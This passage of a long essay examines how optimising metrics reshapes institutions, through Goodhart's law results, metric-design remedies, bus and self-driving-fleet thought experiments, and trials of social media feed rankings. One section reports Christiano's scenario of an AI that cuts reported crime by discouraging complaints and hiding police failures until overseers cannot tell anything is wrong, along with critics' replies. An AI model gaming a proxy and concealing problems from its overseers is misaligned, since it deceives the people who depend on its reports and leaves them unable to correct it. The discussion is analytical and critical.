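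| Cut-off score | Candidates who pass | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.89 |
| 2 | About 1 in 730 | 0.64 |
| 20 | About 2 in a million | 0.51 |

A moderate cut-off works very well, but an extreme one mostly selects for large errors. With a cut-off of 2, a candidate of quality 0 needs an error of at least 2 to pass. Errors above 2 average 3.33 with this distribution, so the candidates of quality 0 who pass score 3.33 on average. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error of only 1, and errors above 1 average 1.67, so those who pass score 2.67 on average. Among all who pass, the worst candidates therefore have the highest average score, and score correlates negatively with quality.

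Even so, choosing people who score above 2 is better than choosing at random, because the best candidates are more than five times as likely to pass as the worst. A negative correlation among top scorers doesn't show that the metric has done harm overall.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four cases by what happens as the cut-off rises towards the highest possible score:

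| Case | Correlation among top scorers | Average goal | An example of when it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum | The goal has a heavy tail and the errors don't |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum | Both are normal, and the goal varies more than the errors |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Only the errors have a heavy tail, and they are independent of the goal |
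| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum | Only the errors have a heavy tail, and they tend to be largest where the goal is lowest |

The invented example is a weak case by these definitions, because the candidates' average quality falls back towards 0.5 and not towards 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper used "strong" to mean a negative correlation, so the example would count as strong by that definition. In one version of Majka and El-Mhamdi's own strong case, doubling an already high cut-off reduces the average goal to about a quarter of its previous value. They also found that errors with a lighter tail make the goal fall faster in this case, so a heavier tail isn't always worse.

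These results refute the idea that optimising a proxy must ruin it. They are much less useful for predicting what will happen to a particular exam or hospital target, because that requires knowing how the largest errors are distributed, and people usually use a proxy because they cannot observe the goal.

The theorems also leave out any response from the population. Raising the cut-off changes who passes, but no candidate studies harder or buys the answers, so the theorems don't show whether optimisation reshapes anything beyond the choice of candidates. A response could also change the errors. Leaked answers may cause a far larger error in an applicant's score than a tired examiner ever would, so gaming could produce a heavy tail where there was none before.

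El-Mhamdi and Hoang do simulate one such response. A recommendation algorithm shows items to a user whose stated tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and a test of the algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the setting with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the setting that satisfied the user most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple example as compelling evidence, but it does show why a metric that is harmless in a fixed population may become harmful once people respond to it.

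### What better metrics cost

If distortion depends on the metric, people can try to design better ones. David Manheim, who had earlier helped to distinguish the four ways for a proxy to fail, reviews the options. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, discusses these among others:

| Remedy | How it limits distortion | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several measures | Neglecting any of them lowers the score | People find the result harder to understand, and one kind of cheating may raise every measure |
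| Auditing behaviour | Someone can notice a problem early | Staff time and money |
| Keeping the measure secret | People can't aim at it directly | It seems unfair, and people eventually work it out |
| Choosing the measure afterwards | People have to act before they know what counts | Feedback comes late, and whoever chooses can favour their friends |
| Randomising the weights | A trick pays off only some of the time | Rewards depend partly on luck |
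| Capping the reward | Nobody gains by going past the target | People may stop trying once they reach it |

A school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic has no reason to protect its art lessons. Manheim suggests that even a crude extra measure, such as time spent on art, would reduce the pressure to cancel them. But adding tests in more subjects won't help if the children are cheating. An audit can use a measure that nobody is paid to raise. For example, a firm that pays its staff for sales can check whether fewer people are coming back to buy again, which would suggest that staff are pushing customers too hard.

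Caps can backfire, as in an example Manheim reports from the psychologist Steven Shorrock about rules that limited airline crews' hours. Once airlines had to record the hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may have become more overworked than before.

Manheim argues from examples and reports no trials of these remedies. Laboratory work on surrogation gives some support for combining measures, but it tested how people thought about a strategy, not whether the strategy succeeded. One advantage of randomisation is that a regulator can randomly assign different metrics to different groups and compare the results to see whether any of the metrics works. Manheim's closest thing to field evidence is for using fewer metrics. He cites research by Imran Rasul and others which found that giving civil servants more autonomy was more effective, and he considers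 autonomy incompatible with extensive measurement.

The case for better design is a good reply to the claim that metrics always do damage, but not to the claim that they reshape what they measure. If recording the hours spent on art keeps art in the timetable, the choice of metric has affected what children do at school.

### Where the four views disagree

The four views differ on whether the outcome depends on which metric is optimised. Espeland and Sauder's account implies that a different ranking would have produced different law schools. In the proxy-failure model, a different metric would sacrifice different things. In performative prediction, the answer depends on how strongly the population responds. A sceptic will suspect that ambitious deans would have competed for much the same students under any formula, just as telecommunications companies would have looked for an advantage under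 any auction rules. Testing this would require changing the formula while keeping the same deans.

Researchers also disagree about whether the activity changes or only the record of it. The police officers Campbell described changed both, and people who think that measures remake the world expect this to be common. Models of strategic classification assume that applicants change only their data, while Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for real improvement. A rise in the measured figures can't settle the matter, because all of these accounts predict one. Settling it requires a second measure of the same activity that nobody has a reason to manipulate.

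How long a change lasts could also differ between places that use the same metric. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the change lasts only as long as the bonus, and Felin and Foss expect false beliefs to fade. But value capture can outlast the reward, and a school that has closed its art department can't reopen it quickly. The basic model of performative prediction represents a habit and a passing reaction in the same way. Removing a metric and observing what happens would help show how long its effects last, but institutions seldom do this on purpose.

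Researchers disagree about whether stronger optimisation makes things worse. In Neth's example it eventually does, after an early improvement, and John and colleagues expect the pressure towards failure to grow with the stakes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results depend on how the errors are distributed, and with normally distributed errors more selection keeps helping. For options traders before 1987, relying more heavily on the formula seems to have made it more accurate. Deciding between these views would require measuring the goal at several levels of pressure on the same metric, not just comparing a rewarded metric with an unrewarded one.

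## Would a different objective make a different world? Thought experiments

Nobody has tested the sceptic's claim that ambitious deans would have behaved much the same under any ranking, but we can at least imagine the comparison in enough detail to see where the outcomes would differ. In both versions, the same optimiser has the same money, information and powers, and starts with the same people. Only the objective differs. We can then compare the effects on the record, the allocation of effort, the selection of people and things, the design of institutions and objects, and people's own aims.

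The people need to be the same in each version of the thought experiment only at the start. If bus passengers later buy cars because of the objective, that is part of the result. But if one version also has a better computer or a larger budget, the difference may come from that instead. The ticket site with three different aims was a comparison of this kind, and it had a formula for how customers would respond. Most cases don't have such a formula, so the writer has to supply each step and the reader has to judge whether it would really happen.

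### A late bus

In an invented example, a bus leaves a stop at minute 0 and others are due at minutes 10, 20, 30 and 40. The second of these is 8 minutes late. If passengers turn up at a steady rate without checking the timetable, the number who arrive during a gap between buses is proportional to its length, g, and they wait g/2 on average. The average wait is therefore

(g₁² + g₂² + …) / 2(g₁ + g₂ + …)

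The gaps between buses are 10, 18, 2 and 10 minutes, so the average wait is 528/80, or 6.6 minutes. It would have been 5 minutes if every bus had been on time. If punctual means within 2 minutes of the timetable, 75% of the buses are punctual.

| What the bus company does | Buses arrive at minute | Punctuality of the buses that run | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 28, 30, 40 | 75% | 6.6 minutes |
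| Cancels the late bus | 10, 30, 40 | 100% | 7.5 minutes |
| Holds the first bus for 4 minutes | 14, 28, 30, 40 | 50% | 6.2 minutes |

A bus company that earns a bonus for punctuality will cancel the late bus, while one that earns a bonus for short waits will hold the first bus to even out the first two gaps, from 10 and 18 minutes to 14 minutes each. The buses, traffic and passengers are the same in both cases, yet each company does something that would cost the other its bonus. The second company could also hold the third bus for 4 minutes, which would reduce the average wait to 5.8 minutes but leave only one bus in four punctual.

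An objective of short waits leaves out the people already on the bus. If the first bus has 30 passengers, holding it delays them by 120 minutes in total. It also cuts the average wait by 0.4 minutes over a period of 40 minutes, which saves 16 minutes of waiting in total if one passenger arrives each minute. The saving exceeds the delay only if more than 7.5 people a minute arrive at the stops that benefit. On a quieter route, the company would earn its bonus even though holding the bus wasted more of its passengers' time than it saved.

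### What each bonus would do to the company

Buses run late every day, so either bonus would soon change how the company runs its service as well as its one-off decisions. A bonus for punctuality gives it a reason to add spare minutes to the timetable. Buses would then seldom be late, but journeys would take longer, and drivers running early would wait at stops until their scheduled departure times. A bonus for short waits makes the timetable less important and makes information about where the buses are more important. The company can hold the first bus at minute 10 only if someone already knows that the second will be 8 minutes late. It would need to track its buses, employ controllers who can speak to the drivers, and perhaps keep a spare bus halfway along the route to fill a gap.

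The two records would also go wrong in different ways. A cancelled bus disappears from the punctuality figures, but the 20-minute gap it leaves stays in the waiting figures. Both companies would probably prefer routes with clear roads, so their choice of routes might not differ much. The effect on people's aims is harder to predict. A driver under the first bonus might take pride in keeping to the timetable, and one under the second might aim to keep an even distance from the bus in front, but the arithmetic doesn't imply that either would.

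The passengers might change more predictably. The formula for the average wait assumes that they turn up without checking the timetable. If the company stops keeping to the timetable, checking it becomes pointless, and more passengers will turn up without doing so, as the formula assumes. If the company keeps to it exactly, passengers will learn the times and arrive a minute or two before the bus, and the formula will overstate how long they wait. Each bonus would therefore change how accurately the formula measures passengers' waits.

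London offers a rough check on this story, because Transport for London pays private companies to run its bus routes and adjusts their pay for reliability. On frequent routes it measures reliability by excess waiting time, the average wait minus what it would have been if every bus had run as scheduled. In the example, excess waiting time is 1.6 minutes if the company does nothing, 2.5 if it cancels the late bus and 1.2 if it holds the first one. London's bus companies do have controllers who track the buses and hold some back, and passengers hear an announcement that the bus is waiting to even out the gaps in the service. On infrequent routes, where people plan around the timetable, the contracts use punctuality instead.

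This fits the second half of the story quite well, although a busy city would want control rooms under almost any contract. The first half is weakest where the punctual company cancels its late bus, which it does only because nobody fines it for cancelling. London's companies lose money for mileage they fail to run for reasons within their control. Real contracts often pay for several things, partly because the people who write them have already thought of the obvious tricks.

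### Routing a fleet of self-driving cars

A self-driving car's objective is partly software, so it is easier to imagine replacing it and leaving everything else alone. In his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) proposed simple formulas for the effects a fleet's choice of routes could have on a city. He meant them as targets that designers could optimise, but they also work as thought experiments.

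One thought experiment is about exhaust fumes. Each second a car is on the road, it incurs a penalty for every person nearby, inversely proportional to the square of their distance, so somebody 5 metres away counts four times as much as somebody 10 metres away. A fleet that minimises travel time will drive past a crowded pavement if that is the quickest way, while a fleet that minimises this penalty will take a longer route through emptier streets. The people who live on those streets would get more traffic than before, but this is an improvement under Gilbert's formula because there are fewer of them.

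A second formula is about road wear. Each trip slightly reduces a road's quality, and when the quality reaches zero the road closes for a week of repairs. Suppose that two roads lead into town and each can take 1,000 trips before it closes. A fleet that always picks the shorter road wears it out after 1,000 trips, while the other is still as good as new. A fleet that picks the smoother, more comfortable road on each trip alternates between them, so both wear out after about 2,000 trips in total and close at about the same time, which can leave nobody with a route into town. Gilbert points out this risk himself.

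The weak point is that cars cause little of the damage to real roads compared with heavy lorries and the weather. A city could also repair one of the roads early. Gilbert suggests a fleet could help by reporting the roads' condition and planning its routes around the repairs.

In another of Gilbert's chains, pedestrians at an open-air market have to stop for passing cars, so they visit fewer shops when traffic is heavy. In his model, people come to the market only if they expect to visit enough shops to make the trip worthwhile, so some of them stop coming, and in time the market may disappear. One could add that once the pedestrians have gone, the street is quicker to drive down, so a fleet that minimises travel time may send even more cars along it. In a further chain of Gilbert's, if routing makes some places easier to reach, people will move there, builders will follow, and the shape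 of the city will change.

Each link is plausible, but the later ones depend on many things besides routing. People choose homes for price, schools and neighbours, and a market can close because its customers have started to shop online. Even a large difference in routes could easily have an effect too small to notice by the last link.

Gilbert's formula for healthy eating shows how a well-meant objective can go wrong. It counts residents as eating well if the extra time they need to reach good food, compared with the easiest bad food, is below some limit. Suppose the limit is 5 minutes, the good shop is 15 minutes away and the burger bar is 8. The difference is 7 minutes, so the resident doesn't count as eating well. The fleet could reduce the difference by taking a faster route to the good shop or a slower one to the burger bar. If it slows the burger bar trip to 11 minutes, the difference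 falls to 4 and the resident counts as eating well, although good food is no closer. Gilbert accepts that a fleet could do this and that people might find it paternalistic, but he doesn't think this is a reason to abandon the idea.

Research on how individual cars learn to drive tends to use much narrower objectives. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the published objectives it examined consistently overlooked economic considerations such as fuel efficiency and cost. Objectives that omit the car's own fuel use are unlikely to include its effects on the market traders it passes. The review discusses an alternative called a "rulebook", a set of driving rules ranked by priority. A rulebook allows an even smaller change of objective, because two fleets could have the same rules in a different order and would behave differently only when the rules conflicted.

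### From driving to the rules of the road

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) later wrote *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They point out that "good" driving could mean not hitting things, saving fuel or arriving sooner. These objectives could lead to different traffic as well as different cars. A fleet that learns to avoid collisions will drive defensively, and they warn that this could disrupt traffic at junctions even if the cars are safe. Human drivers might then learn that they can push in front of a self-driving car because it will always give way, whereas a fleet that learned to save time would teach them that they can't.

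The paper's boldest claim is that roads might change to suit self-driving cars. At a junction where every driver has to stop, people settle who goes first with a wave, a glance or a horn. A company might find it easier to train its cars to use only their distance from other vehicles. If such cars became common, people who relied on gestures would have a harder time, and the company would have a reason to ask for changes to the road or to how people behave on it. Gilbert and his colleagues quote the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who suggested that companies work with governments "to ask people to be lawful and considerate". They also cite the precedent of American cities, where people came to see pedestrians in the road as a problem after cars arrived, and began to call what had been ordinary walking "jaywalking".

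This example changes what the cars can detect but leaves their objective the same. Two fleets with the same objective could differ in whether they detect a wave, and two fleets with different objectives could both fail to respond to it. The example may be right about roads, but it is not good evidence about the effect of changing an objective.

The scenario also requires a very large fleet. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a single technology company whose cars cover a whole city without being accountable to anyone, and they contrast it with a city-run service or a group of start-ups that have to apply for access to each district. The driverless taxis now operating in several American cities are far outnumbered by human drivers, and the companies need permission to be there, so they have to adapt to the road. A fleet might not need to be dominant to affect traffic flow, though. Gilbert cites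 simulations in which self-driving cars could control highway bottlenecks once they made up 10% of the traffic, because the drivers behind them have to slow down when they do.

### Getting what we can measure

In the widely read blog post *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied the same kind of reasoning to a whole society. He argued that machine learning will increase our ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. He contrasted what people want with what they can measure. For example, we want to prevent crime, but we can count only reported crime. We want help working out what is true, but it is easier to measure whether somebody has persuaded us.

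Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first, the easiest ways to do this may be good ones, such as better street lighting. When those run out, the system finds that it can also lower the figure by discouraging complaints, or by hiding police failures so that people feel safe. The citizens and officials who might correct the objective depend on the same reports, so the city seems to them to be doing well. Eventually they can no longer tell that anything is wrong, and even if they could, they could do little about it.

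The early steps in Christiano's story don't require AI. Half a century ago, Campbell described American police departments that failed to record complaints. But researchers found out about those departments, and Christiano's story becomes a catastrophe only if nobody finds out in time, or if finding out no longer helps. His critics have questioned this step. In the discussion below Christiano's post, Carl Shulman replied that people with fairly well-aligned AI systems would immediately use them to build better ones, and would largely reverse things like the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. He therefore thought that a long period of gradual decline between these two outcomes was unstable.

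Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano said that the period he described might look very brief to an outside observer, and that the first part of his post was misleading about this. He focused on that period because he thought it was the last time people could still do something. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The post was about what would happen if they didn't.

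His story doesn't quite isolate the effect of changing the objective. The AI systems in it become more powerful over time, so the outcome depends on optimisation pressure as well as on the objective. The story also compares reported crime with crime itself, which nobody can give to a system as an objective because nobody can observe all of it. A fairer comparison would give two equally powerful systems two objectives that a city could use, such as the number of crimes reported to the police and the number that people mention in an annual survey. The second system would have a reason to influence who answers the survey and what they remember, rather than to discourage complaints to the police.

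Those cities would be different, but perhaps neither would be good. In a comment on Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), a later post that examines Christiano's, Donald Hobson argues that most easily measured goals end in something grotesque if a system optimises them hard enough, and that there is no sharp line between reducing crime through education and reducing it by rewiring people's brains. If he is right, choosing a different measure would greatly change what a very powerful system does but have much less effect on whether we like the result.

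### Two satires

In a satirical thought experiment in *Two Cheers for Anarchism* (2012), James Scott, who wrote about the Prussian forests, imagines that Yale stops using committees to judge its professors and instead counts how often other scholars cite them. The professors wear hats that display their running totals. Once citations determine careers, scholars have a reason to cite their friends and choose popular subjects, so the count becomes a worse guide to quality and also changes what they study.

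Scott's thought experiment changes who decides as well as the objective, because it removes the committees. Some of the damage he describes might come from losing a place where people argue about quality, regardless of what the university counts. The least believable step is that Yale would base the whole decision on a number. If it did, other universities could hire the good scholars it undervalued, at least until they adopted the same count.

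In *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), the British sociologist Michael Young described a country that starts giving out good jobs by merit, defined as intelligence plus effort, instead of by birth and seniority. The narrator is a complacent sociologist writing in 2034. Tests pick out clever working-class children, who leave for better schools and jobs, so the labour movement loses the people who would have led it. Those who fail the tests can no longer tell themselves that they never had a chance. The clever marry one another and try to pass on their position to their children, and the new upper class starts to look hereditary. The story ends in a revolt that kills the narrator.

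In Young's story, the tests are good at finding talent and get better. Using them causes the trouble, and a more accurate test would make it worse. The book is an unusually pure case of a metric reshaping society without failing as a proxy, which people who judge metrics only by their accuracy would have no reason to expect.

Young's comparison has obvious faults. Nobody was optimising anything when a duke's son became a duke, so the comparison isn't between two metrics. Young also gives his future country much better psychology than Britain had in 1958, so science changes along with the objective. The most doubtful step is that the people at the bottom would accept their test results as a measure of their worth. Most people have other sources of self-respect, such as their families or skills that no test covers. The revolt at the end suggests that Young didn't expect them to accept it for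 ever.

### Where the method can mislead

A thought experiment can easily assume its own conclusion. In the bus example, the bonus for punctuality ignores cancelled buses, so the company predictably cancels one. If every bus were on time, neither company would cancel or hold any, and the average wait would be 5 minutes under both bonuses. The two objectives lead to different decisions only when something goes wrong. If an 8-minute delay happened in one of every ten 40-minute periods and the other nine ran perfectly, the average wait would be 5.25 minutes for the company that cancels and 5.12 for the company that holds. The difference between them would shrink from 1.3 minutes to about 8 seconds. We can't tell from the example which of these differences is closer to the truth for a real route, because that depends on how often its buses are late.

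A thought experiment can also attribute an effect to the objective when something else caused it. Gilbert models a trip as worth taking if its value to the passenger is at least the fare plus the cost of their time. Suppose a trip is worth $12, takes half an hour and has a fare of $5. Someone who values their time spent driving at $20 an hour will stay at home, because the total cost is $15. In a self-driving car they can read or sleep, so they might value that time at only $10 an hour. The total cost then falls to $10, and they take the trip. The extra trips increase traffic and carbon dioxide emissions, but this would happen whether the fleet was minimising travel time or exhaust fumes. To isolate the effect of the objective, we would have to compare two self-driving fleets with different objectives, not a self-driving fleet with today's traffic.

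People affected by an objective may also respond to it. A bus company that cancelled too many buses could lose its contract, and its passengers could complain or take the train. A shopkeeper who lost customers because of a fleet's routing could sue, and a rival fleet could pick up those customers. These responses usually weaken the effect of an objective, which is why so many of the stories above need a monopoly. But leaving can also make the effect last longer. If the passengers who can afford cars give up on the bus, those who remain may have less influence with the council, and the service may stay bad even after somebody corrects the bonus.

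Long stories also tend to seem more likely than they are, because each new detail makes the whole story easier to picture. A chain of five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has only about a 33% chance of reaching the end. In his reply to Christiano, Wei Dai worried that a vivid story about one risk from AI would stick in readers' minds and lead them to think it was the main or only one. Readers also fill in what a story leaves out. Shulman complained that a Vox article had taken Christiano to be describing a future without robot armies, and Christiano agreed that he had failed to make the ending clear.

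However, the 33% applies to one particular route, and there may be many others to a similar outcome. Estimating how likely the whole class of outcomes is requires a judgement that can't be worked out from the story about reported crime. Christiano gave one on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure covers every kind of alignment failure and already allows for the chance that people succeed.

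A thought experiment can still refute a general claim. The late bus is a counterexample to the claim that competent managers would do the same thing under any sensible objective, because two sensible objectives require opposite decisions. A thought experiment can also show which facts matter. Whether holding a bus helps passengers depends on how many are on board and how many are waiting further along, and a transport authority can count both.

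With software, researchers can test a different objective instead of only imagining its effects. In an ablation study, they remove one part of a system's reward, retrain the system and see what it does differently. Gilbert and colleagues recommend that designers document these studies and also measure behaviour that the reward doesn't include. They warn that several definitions of the reward may still seem workable afterwards. In a simulator, the programmer also decides how pedestrians and other drivers behave, so an ablation study can show how the cars being trained would respond to a new objective, but not how the rest of the city would respond.

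Researchers could study bus routes whose contracts switched from measuring punctuality to measuring passengers' waiting time. If the explanation is right, cancellations should fall and drivers should spend more time holding at stops, compared with similar routes that kept their old contracts.

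## What happened when platforms and rankings changed their formulas

Social media companies often change their formulas, but how much we can learn from a change depends on how well it isolates the effect of the objective. When a company changes the formula for everyone on the same day, no users stay on the old one for comparison. The clearest evidence therefore comes from researchers who compared feeds directly or changed the feed for only some users.

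### Different feeds for the same users

Most large platforms order a user's feed by the engagement they predict for each post, meaning likes, replies and viewing time. Engagement is a proxy for what the user wants to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared ranking by engagement with two alternatives on Twitter, now X. Over about two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

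Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Users valued the engagement ranking's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06) but its political tweets less (by 0.18).

The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, and the reduced exposure to opponents was a new problem. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, the feed had much less hostility and no extra tweets from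 the reader's own side.

This is good evidence that the objective affects which tweets people see, because each user rated both sets. But the feeds also had different tweets to choose from. The engagement ranking could include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, while the third feed had only about twenty tweets available, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. Nobody used any of these feeds for long enough to show a lasting effect.

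### Changing the feed at random

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested how re-ranking feeds affects attitudes, in an experiment with 1,256 users of X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025. A browser extension, like the one in the search-result experiment, re-sorted each person's feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension spent a week moving such posts far down some people's feeds and adding more of them to other people's. Each of these two groups had its own control group.

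On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The margin of error around each estimate reaches almost to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because opposite treatments had opposite effects of similar size. The treatments also changed how angry and sad people felt while reading, by about 4 or 5 points out of 100, but this was no longer detectable in the final survey, the day after the treatment ended. Because that survey came so soon, the change in warmth may not have lasted much longer.

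A much longer trial found a smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to their ordinary feed or to one of five new rankings, three of which had won a competition. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also demoted insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged party stereotypes and the other with posts that supporters of both parties would probably value. The fifth added posts from reputable news organisations.

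Together, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. This result is weak on its own because the researchers tested ten main outcomes. Even if none of them had really changed, at least one would pass the usual 5% test about 40% of the time, assuming the outcomes were independent. The evidence is stronger because the estimates for all five rankings point in the same direction and the experiment on X found something similar.

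The new rankings also cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. The increase suggests that X's own ranking was not the best possible one for keeping people on the site. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. As in the thought experiments, a better result on one measure came with a worse one on another. The researchers found no significant effect on participants' well-being or knowledge of the news.

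### An effect that outlasted the feed

X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 Americans to one or the other for seven weeks in 2023. People who were moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and immigration. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect.

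This seems to be because the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after they switched it off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the old formula still influenced what they saw. Because users were randomly assigned to change feeds, this is strong evidence that a practice can outlast the formula that encouraged it. It also complicates the earlier comparison by Milli and colleagues, because the ranking had probably influenced whom their users followed before the study began.

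The two feeds draw on different accounts as well as ordering posts differently, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the objective. The reshaping was also real but limited: people changed some of their opinions and whom they followed, but there was no detectable effect on which party they supported.

### Why these trials can miss the largest effects

In each of these experiments, the people who wrote the posts had almost no reason to write differently. A newspaper, for example, might choose between an angry headline and a calm one for the same story. Under the present ranking, the angry headline might attract 1,000 readers and the calm one 700. If everyone had a new ranking, the figures might be 600 and 900.

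| Users with the new ranking | Readers with an angry headline | Readers with a calm headline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 700 |
| 1% | 996 | 702 |
| 50% | 800 | 800 |
| All | 600 | 900 |

The newspaper does better with angry headlines until half of all users have the new ranking. In a trial with 1% of users, it therefore keeps writing them, and the people in the trial see the same headlines in a different order. Running the trial for longer wouldn't change this. The researchers could conclude that the new ranking does very little, even if it would change every headline once the whole platform adopted it.

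Companies' own tests have the same weakness because, according to *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), a company can't easily put different producers under different formulas, and producers take time to adapt. Browser extensions have a further limit. According to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), researchers have little access to the full stock of posts that the platform could have displayed. They mostly rearrange what the existing formula has already chosen.

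Stray and colleagues expect that hostility would fall further if a platform adopted one of their rankings for everyone, because journalists and politicians would then write more constructively. That may be right, but their trial can't confirm it. Writers might instead learn to produce posts that a language model classifies as compassionate. Testing this requires cases in which a formula changed for the people who write posts as well as those who read them.

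### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research that people feel better after using social media to connect with those they care about. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs how Facebook turned this aim into a formula. The goal was users' well-being, and the proxy was the number of interactions they found meaningful. Facebook surveyed thousands of people about what they had found meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and used its predictions to rank posts.

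*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on leaked documents, describes the points system Facebook used internally. A like was worth 1 point, a reshare without added text 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. An argument could therefore earn far more points than a post that people quietly enjoyed.

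That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that publishers had a reason to make more of them. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If a quarter of those comments had counted as substantial, that quarter would have carried the same weight as 120,000 likes before any adjustments. BuzzFeed had trouble reaching people with its posts about animals and self-care.

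Political parties made a similar complaint. Facebook staff wrote in an internal document from April 2019 that European politicians thought the change had made politics worse, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021). Parties in Poland spoke of a "social civil war" online. One party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Other parties said the formula was pushing them towards more extreme policies, which would mean it affected their positions as well as their messaging.

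Facebook's own researchers took these complaints seriously. According to CJR (2021), they wrote in memos that the feed was becoming angrier, and concluded that publishers and political parties were changing their posts to provoke outrage. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, disputed the wider accusation, saying that ranking changes had not caused the world's divisions and that these had been growing for decades. His reply appears on the website of News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body with its own quarrel with Facebook. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage* quotes a later statement by Zuckerberg that people were using leaked documents selectively to give a false picture of the company.

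Stone's reply is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for political division in general, but it doesn't address whether a party's staff wrote different posts after 2018. The documents are valuable evidence on that question because Facebook's staff recorded the complaints privately and had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. The 80% figure, though, is a party's estimate of its own conduct, and politicians would rather blame an algorithm for negative campaigning than admit to choosing it. European politics was also changing in 2018 for many other reasons.

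*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that people shared local Republican parties' Facebook posts about 1.7 million times in the first half of 2019, twice as often as local Democratic parties' posts, though the Democrats posted more. Reactions to Republican posts had risen sharply in the autumn of 2018. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* notes that no such rise occurred on Twitter, which makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation. However, Facebook had announced the change several months before the rise, and Reuning acknowledged that nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. The study also measures which posts spread, so it doesn't show whether the parties changed what they wrote.

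### How newspapers responded to an earlier change

The best evidence about producers comes from Facebook's updates in December 2013 and August 2014, which changed its formula to favour high-quality news. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) used German newspapers' print editions to help work out how the papers responded on Facebook. They report that the political viewpoints in the news each paper supplied there became less concentrated, by about half a standard deviation.

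Print is a good comparison because the same newsroom produces it in the same political climate, but Facebook doesn't rank it. This makes the study much better than the 2018 documents at separating the formula's effect from other causes. The comparison's main weakness is that an editor who commissions a wider range of stories for Facebook may print them too, which would make it understate the effect. Newspapers may also have published much the same journalism as before and only promoted a different part of it.

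Studies of what users see often try to exclude publishers' responses to formula changes. For example, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, a 2025 study of Facebook's later updates, stresses the need to control for changes in how much news publishers supply. This makes sense for measuring a formula's direct effect on visibility, but if publishers supply less news because of the formula, it also removes the formula's effect on supply from the results.

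### YouTube's change from views to watch time

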